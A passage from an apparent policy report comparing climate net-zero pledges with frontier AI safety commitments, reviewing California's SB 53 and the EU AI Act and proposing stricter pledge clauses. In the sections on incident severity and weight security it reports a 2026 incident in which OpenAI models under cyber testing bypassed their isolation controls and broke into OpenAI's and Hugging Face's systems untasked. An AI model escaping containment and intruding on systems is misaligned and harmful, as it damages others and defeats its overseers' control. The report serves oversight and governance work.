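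Loosening the rules halted the departures only briefly. HSBC left in July 2025, and UBS and Barclays left in August. In its *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance*, HSBC credited the alliance with helping banks set their first targets and said it remained "resolute" in its own ambition for 2050. The alliance then asked its members to vote on whether to replace membership with guidance, and UNEP FI, the UN body that convened it, announced that the alliance would pause its activities during the vote. The alliance closed in October 2025 (Jessop, 2025, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*).

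The Dutch bank Triodos, which had wanted strict rules, also left the alliance in April 2025 because of the vote to loosen them. Its chief economist, Stegeman (2025), argued in *Netherlands* that ambition collapses when promises "threaten to bite", and that voluntary frameworks are not up to the task. He may be partly right, since a bank that expected to meet its 2030 targets cheaply would have had more reason to put up with hostile politicians. But political pressure explains much better which banks left first and when. HSBC and Barclays left even though the rules had been loosened, which suggests that strictness was not the main problem.

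The two causes are also connected. An antitrust complaint needs an agreement between competitors, and a rule about whom every member must stop financing looks more like such an agreement than general advice does. Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner of California, told Insurance Journal that the accusations had no merit. Insurers left even though their own lawyers had given them similar assurances. The asset managers' alliance suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock left, and later stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

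AI companies could face the same problem. Rival developers restrict competition very little by each agreeing to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If they agreed to delay their models, a hostile official could call them a cartel. A stricter Seoul text would therefore be safer if it added duties to disclose and to accept checks, and let each company decide on its own releases.

### Who is missing from the AI pledges

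The 20 Seoul signatories do not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, three of China's leading model developers. DeepSeek was one of 17 companies that made comparable promises through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, so absence from the Seoul list does not show that a company objects to safety pledges. Six of the 16 companies that made the earlier White House pledges are also missing from the Seoul list: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most of these six are better known for using or supplying AI than for building the most capable general-purpose models.

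Amazon and Microsoft are the most obvious absentees from the White House accord, since both signed at Seoul and have published safety frameworks. The signatures cannot show whether either company refused or was never invited. Microsoft does not seem to avoid new pledges in general, because it is one of the five companies behind the Dumfries House Principles.

Vaguer pledges do not always attract more signatures. Deutscher noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that the companies that signed the accord already followed several of its practices. Joining required little change from them, yet the accord has only six signatories. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much more detailed than the accord or the Seoul text, and more than 20 companies had signed it by August 2025, within weeks of its publication. They included Amazon, Anthropic,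 Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, though many of the others were small firms with no frontier model. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying it went beyond the law.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them a ready-made way to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to persuade the regulator some other way. The Seoul commitments gave companies no such reason to sign. These pledges went to different groups of companies at different times, so comparing them provides only weak evidence, but it suggests that a strict text can attract signatures if staying out also has a disadvantage.

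### Why the UN group asks for law

In Recommendation 10, the UN High-Level Expert Group proposes regulation to reach companies that never join voluntary pledges. Its premise is that "voluntary commitments can only take us so far". In 2022, most private and state-owned businesses had no net-zero target. Regulation would also remove "the risk that laggards will take market share from leaders".

Suppose two steelmakers each sell steel at $500 a tonne, and cleaner production adds $50. If only one switches, it loses customers who buy on price to the other. If a law makes both switch, a company that had pledged to do so no longer loses those sales. Similarly, a law requiring testing would keep an AI developer that delays a model to test it from losing customers to rivals, at least those the law covers.

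The group does not expect law to replace voluntary work. Voluntary schemes try out practices, campaigns spread the good ones, standards bodies turn them into ground rules, and governments adopt the rules. *Accelerating the road to net-zero regulations* (Broekhoff, 2022) adds that companies not yet ready for the full criteria need "on-ramps". McKenna repeated the case for law in 2024, when she asked governments to regulate pledges "to address competitive issues" (Africa Science News, *UN High-Level Expert Group Chair issues progress report*).

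Governments have followed the advice unevenly. The UN High-Level Expert Group's progress report found that the number of G20 policies aimed at companies, cities and regions had tripled since 2020, but few mentioned net zero explicitly. Only the EU required companies to adopt and publish transition plans in line with the Paris Agreement. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to drop the duty to adopt such plans. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped defending its climate disclosure rule in court in March 2025. Political pressure can therefore weaken laws as well as alliances, although a bank can leave an alliance without the public process a government needs to repeal a duty.

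Some evidence suggests that legal duties change behaviour. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to comparable European companies after they had to start reporting them in their annual reports. This is encouraging for AI laws built on disclosure, because the rule required only reporting. But an AI developer that reports a dangerous capability may not know how to remove it, whereas a company that has measured its emissions can see how to burn less fuel.

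### Legal duties for frontier developers

Two laws now turn parts of the Seoul commitments into legal duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice details how companies that sign it can comply with the Act.

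| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Publishing a framework | Required, with a yearly review | Under the code, the framework goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
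| Following it | Required | The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code must also implement their framework |
| Reporting incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay" under the Act; first report within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside review | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | The code requires independent evaluators, with exceptions |
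| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 goes further than the Seoul text. It covers catastrophic risks from models that a company uses only internally. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, whereas the Seoul preamble sets no deadline. A company may redact trade secrets, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, give its reasons, and keep the original for five years. The law bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects certain employees who report dangers.

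The EU rules are stronger than California's on outside review and penalties. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026. The code lets a signatory go without independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched and found no one qualified. Signatories also send much of what they write to the AI Office and not to the public, so an investor may learn more from a Californian framework.

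Both laws apply even to companies that have not signed a voluntary commitment, which was the main aim of recommendation 10. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are, so it would cover a DeepSeek or Alibaba model that met the systemic-risk test. Meta has to comply with the Act even though it rejected the code.

A developer that learns to train an equally capable and dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power could fall below California's computing threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but SB 53 has no such mechanism. California's revenue limit resembles one of Broekhoff's on-ramps because it spares start-ups most of the requirements, but it also spares a small company with a very capable model.

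New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has legislated too, and California's new law on audit standards may help with outside review. Several climate criteria still have no counterpart in SB 53 or the EU rules, neither of which requires a developer to set dated interim targets, publish its safety budget or align its lobbying with its pledge.

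### Delay or groundwork

Climate reporting is the clearest case of voluntary practice turning into law. At first, companies chose what to disclose and how. A task force then issued a common set of recommendations in 2017, researchers used it to compare companies, and regulators later built it into mandatory standards. Saeri and colleagues place AI at the start of the same path. In their sample of the 100 largest listed companies, 32% did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among general-purpose AI developers, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies when the researchers drew the sample, so these figures do not describe the leading Seoul signatories. They do suggest that companies left to choose will report the more familiar risks, and that a disclosure law should name the risks they must cover. The EU code names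 four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The frontier laws also draw on earlier pledges. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds, mitigations, protection of unreleased weights and internal governance, all of which appear in paragraphs II, III and VI of the Seoul commitments. Seoul may not deserve most of the credit, though. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and California's SB 1047 already called for written safety protocols when Senator Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the summit. The summit probably contributed by spreading the practice. A dozen companies had frameworks by the time legislators drafted SB 53, which made it hard to argue that developers could not write them.

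The same history gives some support to the argument that pledges delay law. SB 1047 failed four months after Seoul, and SB 53 was narrower. However, Governor Newsom's veto message objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use, and AI companies would have had reasons to oppose the bill even without a pledge. Nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the Seoul summit. The record is more consistent with pledges supplying the content of law than with pledges preventing it, but it does not rule out that they helped make the law milder.

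SB 53 copies the structure of the Seoul text and also its weakest feature, which is that each developer sets its own thresholds. The law punishes a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. For example, a developer takes on legal risk by writing "we will delay release until an outside laboratory has tested the model", but hardly any by writing "we will consider outside testing".

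Companies can also keep their ambitious commitments out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. The separation protects Anthropic from a penalty for missing an ambitious voluntary commitment, which is useful if it encourages companies to keep trying stricter practices. However, readers must check which document contains a promise before assuming that California can enforce it. Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise little by writing minimum safeguards into the law, as the UN group wanted regulators to do with net-zero plans. They would first need thresholds that different assessors could apply in the same way.

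## Criteria that AI pledges need and climate lists lack

The UN High-Level Expert Group's recommendations on carbon credits, nature and development finance address problems that AI developers mostly do not have. Much of the reasoning behind them still applies to AI, but the rules need new wording. AI pledges also need some rules of their own, because dangers such as the theft of a model have no equivalent in emissions.

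### Good works cannot offset a breached threshold

A company that buys a carbon credit pays someone else to avoid or remove a tonne of emissions. Under recommendation 3, a company cannot use credits to meet its interim targets. If its target for 2030 is 50,000 tonnes and it emits 60,000, it has missed the target even if it buys credits for the other 10,000. The UN High-Level Expert Group encourages companies that meet their targets to buy credits for their remaining emissions. Each credit must fund a cut that would not otherwise have happened ("additionality"), and the cut must last ("permanence").

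AI developers have an even weaker case for offsets. A tonne saved in Kenya and a tonne emitted in Texas at least affect the same atmosphere, whereas a grant for safety research does nothing to stop someone who is already using the developer's model to plan an attack. An AI version of the rule could read:

> A company may not cite research grants, free access for charities or other good works to justify training, using or releasing, without adequate safeguards, a model that has crossed a threshold.

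A company's written reasons for releasing a model should rely only on safeguards that reduce the risk from that model. An outsider could check this by reading those reasons.

The Seoul preamble could cause confusion because it lists the protection of model weights alongside research on societal risks and AI for "the world's greatest challenges". Scorecards that average across commitments have a similar effect. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledges, the overall average was far higher than the average for protecting weights.

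One objection is that withholding a model also does harm. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman give new treatments and better cyber defence as reasons to keep building. A company can fairly weigh such benefits when it sets a threshold, but should not raise them for the first time after a model has crossed it.

Cyber defence is a harder case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief period to find and fix flaws before attackers gain the same capabilities. If a company gives its model to defenders first and they repair the flaws it can exploit, the model becomes less dangerous. Those repairs count as a safeguard if an outside assessor can confirm them.

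### Who bears the risk and who has a say

In Recommendation 7, the group tells companies to end deforestation in their supply chains by 2025 and draws attention to Indigenous peoples' land rights. In Recommendation 9, it asks multinationals and banks to invest far more in developing countries, where capital for renewable energy can cost up to seven times as much as in rich ones. It also suggests that companies draw up their plans with workers, unions and communities. All three reflect the principle that people burdened by a decision should share in its benefits and have a say in it.

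The risks of AI reach more people than its benefits do. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A pandemic that began with an AI-assisted attack would reach those regions too.

Under paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, companies take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments. The 20 signatories are based in only six countries, and 11 are American. People in other countries depend on what these companies and their home governments decide.

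No company could get eight billion people to consent to a threshold. A more realistic standard comes from Rost, who asks whether affected people have a practical way to challenge, review and override a decision. He applies it to American defendants whose judges use risk-scoring software. They cannot inspect the software, but they can at least appeal. Someone in Jakarta who objects to a threshold in an AI company's framework has no equivalent. A modest first step would be:

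> Before a company sets or loosens a threshold, it states publicly who the model could harm, consults some of those people who live outside its home country, and answers their objections.

The evidence would be the submissions and the company's replies, all dated before the decision. This still falls short of Rost's standard, because the company could listen without changing anything. The rule is an inference from recommendations 7 and 9, which do not mention AI.

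### How AI risk differs from emissions

A company that emits 3,000 tonnes too many this year can emit 3,000 fewer next year, but an AI developer may be unable to make up for a broken pledge later, because much of the harm could come in one event. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* notes that OpenAI's framework defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

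The Hugging Face incident of 2026 was a milder example. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of the company's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A yearly report would have come far too late to limit the damage.

AI risk also changes with each new model, while a steelworks emits about the same amount each year. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same, a danger that emissions reports do not pose.

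The Seoul preamble already covers part of this with its "current best practices", such as external red-teaming and protecting unreleased weights. In AGORA's copy, signatories also commit to working toward information sharing, guarding against insider threats, and publicly reporting their models' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses.

The table compares the Seoul text with seven further criteria. "New" marks a criterion inferred from the nature of AI risk rather than taken from an existing proposal. The wording of every rule below is this report's own.

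| Criterion | Closest Seoul wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checks triggered by capability or training scale | Paragraph I: before deployment, and "as appropriate" before and during training | Existing proposals |
| Security of model weights | Preamble: "invest in" security; paragraph III: "robust" controls | Existing practice; the outside test as a condition of training is new |
| Incident reports within a fixed time | Preamble: rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Existing laws and proposals |
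| A named person with power to halt | Paragraph VI: "roles" and "responsibilities" | New |
| Protection for staff who report breaches | None | Existing law; new as a test for pledges |
| Confidential disclosure to a competent body | Paragraph VII: companies "should" share with trusted actors | Existing practice |
| A rule on rivals that do not reciprocate | None | Company policies; the limits on exceptions are new |

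### Checks tied to models as well as dates

A company that releases a model every three months releases twenty in five years. Under the UN group's five-year cycle, it could write a plan for the first model and revise it only after the twentieth. Even with a yearly review, three of every four models would come out between reviews.

Tying checks to the scale of training gives the earliest warning, since a company knows before a training run starts how much computing power it will use. But a better algorithm can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, so the company also has to test what the model can do. Checks on set dates are still needed because users may discover new ways to misuse a model long after its release.

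> A company assesses a model before and during each frontier training run, before any internal use or release, after its capability rises by a set amount, and at least every six months.

To check compliance, an outsider could compare a dated list of assessments with a dated list of training runs and releases.

OpenAI already supports much of this. According to Blockport, it calls for safety documentation during training, reviews its governance framework at least every 12 months, and updates the framework whenever a model's capabilities change materially.

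Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki also supports using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI has decided to publish how its own scores have changed and wants the first shared check to examine how well people can monitor a model.

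OpenAI proposes combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Bengio and colleagues' findings support this, because they show that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. These techniques could make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity.

### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model permanently, without the safeguards the company runs on its own servers. The company can also lose control of a model by licensing its weights to a careless customer. The UN group's warning against transferring fossil fuel assets to new owners, who could go on burning the fuel, applies here too.

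METR found that 11 of the 12 frameworks published by December 2025, all except Naver's, covered the security of model weights. Companies evidently accept that they should protect weights, but outsiders have little evidence of how well they do so.

> Before training a model that may cross a threshold, a company has outside testers confirm that its security would stop the kinds of attacker listed in its framework. It never gives the model's weights to anyone with weaker security.

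The testers could publish the date of the test, the kinds of attacker they imitated and whether they got in, without explaining how. No company can promise to stop every attacker, but this rule would require it to disclose which kinds it could not stop.

The intruder may also be the model itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems after the Hugging Face incident. By November it was training its models without an internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The outside testers should therefore test whether a model can get out of the developer's systems as well as whether an attacker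 can get in.

### Incident reports within a fixed time

If one company's model escapes its test environment, other developers' models may have the same weakness, and the risk grows each day those developers don't know about it. Medicine has a system for sharing this kind of information. Rost points to the US regulator's database of harmful events involving medical devices, which covers more than 1,250 devices that use AI. He found no standard reporting system for the sentencing software.

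Several laws already set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and OpenAI has taken voluntary steps toward reporting them. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. Five days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common incident reporting protocols.

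A fast public report could be wrong, or could describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Two deadlines would reduce both problems:

> A company reports a serious incident to a competent body within 72 hours of discovering it, and publishes a summary within 30 days.

Each report should give the date the problem began, the date staff noticed it and the date they reported it. Suppose a filter fails on 1 March, staff notice on 1 June and the company reports it on 3 June. The company has met the deadline, but readers can see that its monitoring missed the fault for three months. By this measure, Anthropic's eleven-month gap would have looked much worse than a late report.

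### A named person with power to halt

A board committee that meets every few months cannot act in time to stop a model that is breaking into another company's systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page in November. But someone still has to give the order, and that person may be reluctant if a commercial launch depends on the job.

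> A company names one senior person, and a deputy, who can stop any training run, internal use or release without anyone's approval. The company may not dismiss or penalise them for doing so in good faith.

The company could show compliance by publishing the two posts, the results of regular drills and a record of each time someone used the power. None of the OpenAI proposals described here requires a named individual, so this rule is an inference from how quickly an incident can spread.

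False alarms would be expensive. If a training run uses 100,000 chips at a hypothetical $2 an hour each, halting it for a day costs $4.8 million. A company could limit the cost by having its board review every halt within a day or two. The board should need more evidence to restart the run than the officer needed to stop it, because restarting wrongly could do far more harm than a few idle days.

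The officer also needs to know when to act. By METR's count, only six of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting both deployment and development.

### Protection for staff who report breaches

Outsiders learned of the apparent shortfall in OpenAI's 20% pledge mainly from former staff and unnamed sources. Employees often know that a company has broken its pledge long before an auditor could find out, but they risk their jobs and sometimes valuable shares by saying so.

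> Staff may confidentially report a suspected breach to a named outside body, and the company may not punish them or use a secrecy agreement against them for doing so.

The company could publish the clause from its employment contracts. Each year, it could also publish the number of reports and their outcomes. At a small company, the number alone could identify someone, so the outside body might publish one total for several companies.

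California protects certain employees by law. Companies' own arrangements are less clear. Blockport reports that OpenAI's staff can flag incidents internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, has protocols for "employee discussions" with assessors from four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). Allowing staff to talk to outsiders is a weaker safeguard than protecting them from dismissal.

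Companies could reasonably object that an angry employee might leak the weights or a dangerous method. The rule limits this risk because it protects only reports to one body that can keep secrets.

### Confidential disclosure to a competent body

Some facts about a model are too dangerous to publish, but if a company shares them with no one, outsiders have to trust the company. Paragraph VII of the commitments calls for companies to share such facts with their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

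The United States has begun to build such a channel. According to EY, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, announced agreements with several developers in May 2026 for access to their models before release. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday describes this as voluntary for developers. For a company that releases a model every three months, the review could take up to a third of the time between releases.

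In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates urged Trump in September to publish the framework behind the order. They objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier systems. Their complaint was about the rules of the process, which the government could publish without revealing anything about a particular model.

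> If a company withholds information from the public for safety reasons, it gives that information in full, under published rules, to a body with the skill to judge it. That body may publish its own conclusions.

As evidence, the company would list the kinds of information it had withheld, and the body would confirm that it had received that information. A single government may be a poor choice for this role if it also wants its country's companies to outcompete foreign ones. If a second body, such as another country's testing institute, also received the information, it would be harder for either to ignore bad news.

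### What happens if rivals do not reciprocate

Competition is the main reason companies give for not holding back alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

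A company's pledge should therefore say in advance what it will do if its rivals press on. Whether their conduct is a good excuse depends on the danger:

- Misuse. An attacker needs only one unguarded model. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 2% a year with one such model on the market and 2.2% with two. A company that holds back alone lowers the chance by only 0.2 percentage points.
- Loss of control. Suppose instead that each model has a 1% chance a year of escaping its developer. Two models bring the total to about 2%, so a company that holds back alone halves the risk, whatever its rival does.

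A rival's recklessness can therefore justify relaxing some protections against misuse, but never the controls that contain a company's own model. This distinction is an inference, and neither OpenAI's clause on rivals nor Anthropic's policy is based on it. Both companies judge for themselves when a rival's conduct justifies a change.

> A company lists the safeguards it will keep whatever its rivals do. It relaxes any other safeguard for at most 90 days at a time, and only after an outside body confirms that a rival has released a comparable model without that safeguard.

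The evidence would be the list, the outside body's finding and the exception's expiry date. Without an expiry date, a brief lapse by one developer could permanently lower the standard for all of them. Each company should adopt the rule separately to avoid antitrust trouble.

Some people would prefer no exception, and others doubt that companies can solve the problem themselves. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, responded to the employees' statement by saying that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. A company could write and publish a rule on rivals now.

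### Paragraph IV, redrafted

The present paragraph IV lets each company judge for itself whether it can safely continue with a model that has reached a threshold. A version that passes both the climate tests and the new ones could read:

1. For each threshold, we will publish the test results that count as reaching it. If our tests cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, we will act as if it has.
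2. We will test each model before and during training, before internal use or release, after any set rise in capability, and at least every six months for as long as anyone can use it.
3. When a model reaches a threshold, we will stop training, using and releasing it until an independent assessor confirms that our safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold. Another body will choose the assessor, who may publish conclusions without our consent. If we plan to publish a model's weights, the assessor will test it with the safeguards removed.
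4. Our chief safety officer and a named deputy may each order a stop at any time. Only our board may lift it, after hearing from the assessor.
5. Before we train a model that may reach a threshold, outside testers will confirm that our security stops the attackers listed in our framework. We will not pass its weights to anyone with weaker security.
6. We will report serious incidents and missed duties to a named public body within 72 hours of discovery, and to the public within 30 days. That body will receive in full whatever we withhold from the public.
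7. Our staff may report suspected breaches to the same body in confidence, and we will not punish them for it.
8. We will not count research funding or other good works as a safeguard.
9. We will keep our controls on containment whatever our rivals do. We will relax other safeguards only if the public body confirms that a rival has released a comparable model without them, and for at most 90 days at a time.
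10. Within six months of signing, we will publish a plan with dated steps, a budget, staff numbers and the link to executives' pay. Every year after that, an independent auditor will report in a common format on whether we have kept this paragraph.
11. Before we set or loosen a threshold, we will give 30 days' notice, consult people at home and abroad whom the model could harm, answer their objections and publish an outside review.
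12. We will publish our positions on AI bills and those of our trade associations. We will not lobby against a law that would require what we promise here, and we will leave an association that persists in doing so.
13. If we miss a duty, we will put it right before we release a more capable model. The host governments will hear complaints and may remove us from the list of signatories.

### What a company would lose by signing

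A company's largest loss is the final decision about its own models. Under clause 3, OpenAI's leaders would have needed an outside assessor's agreement before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic would have had to stop work on any model that met its threshold for automated research until an assessor approved the safeguards.

Companies lose revenue while they wait for an assessor. Suppose each new model brings in an extra $300 million a month until its successor replaces it three months later. If every assessment takes a month and starts only when the model is finished, the company loses $300 million per model, or $1.2 billion of the $3.6 billion it would otherwise earn from these models each year. If assessors work alongside the developers and add only a week at the end, the loss falls to about $280 million a year. Companies that sign would therefore have a strong financial reason to let assessors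 start early.

Monitoring also costs money because it uses computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI accepted this overhead, while Anthropic argued that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power a task needs, a company with 120 units has 100 left for the work it monitors, while a rival that does not sign can use all 120.

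Definite promises also create legal risk. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, but a violation could bring millions of dollars in fines. A company that copied the 13 clauses into the framework it publishes under that law would give its critics many more promises to check.

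Finally, the company would lose some freedom to change its commitments. When OpenAI signed at Seoul, its vice president Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Under the redraft, OpenAI could still tighten its safeguards immediately, but it would have to explain its reasons before loosening a threshold.

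Probably few companies would sign all 13 clauses while their rivals stayed out. One remedy is to have the burdensome clauses on outside approval and rivals take effect only once a stated number of frontier developers have signed. OpenAI may be open to something like this, since it said in September 2026 that it would work with other developers on common standards "with or without government support". The clauses on staff, incident reports and the power to halt are much less burdensome, and a company could adopt them without waiting for others.
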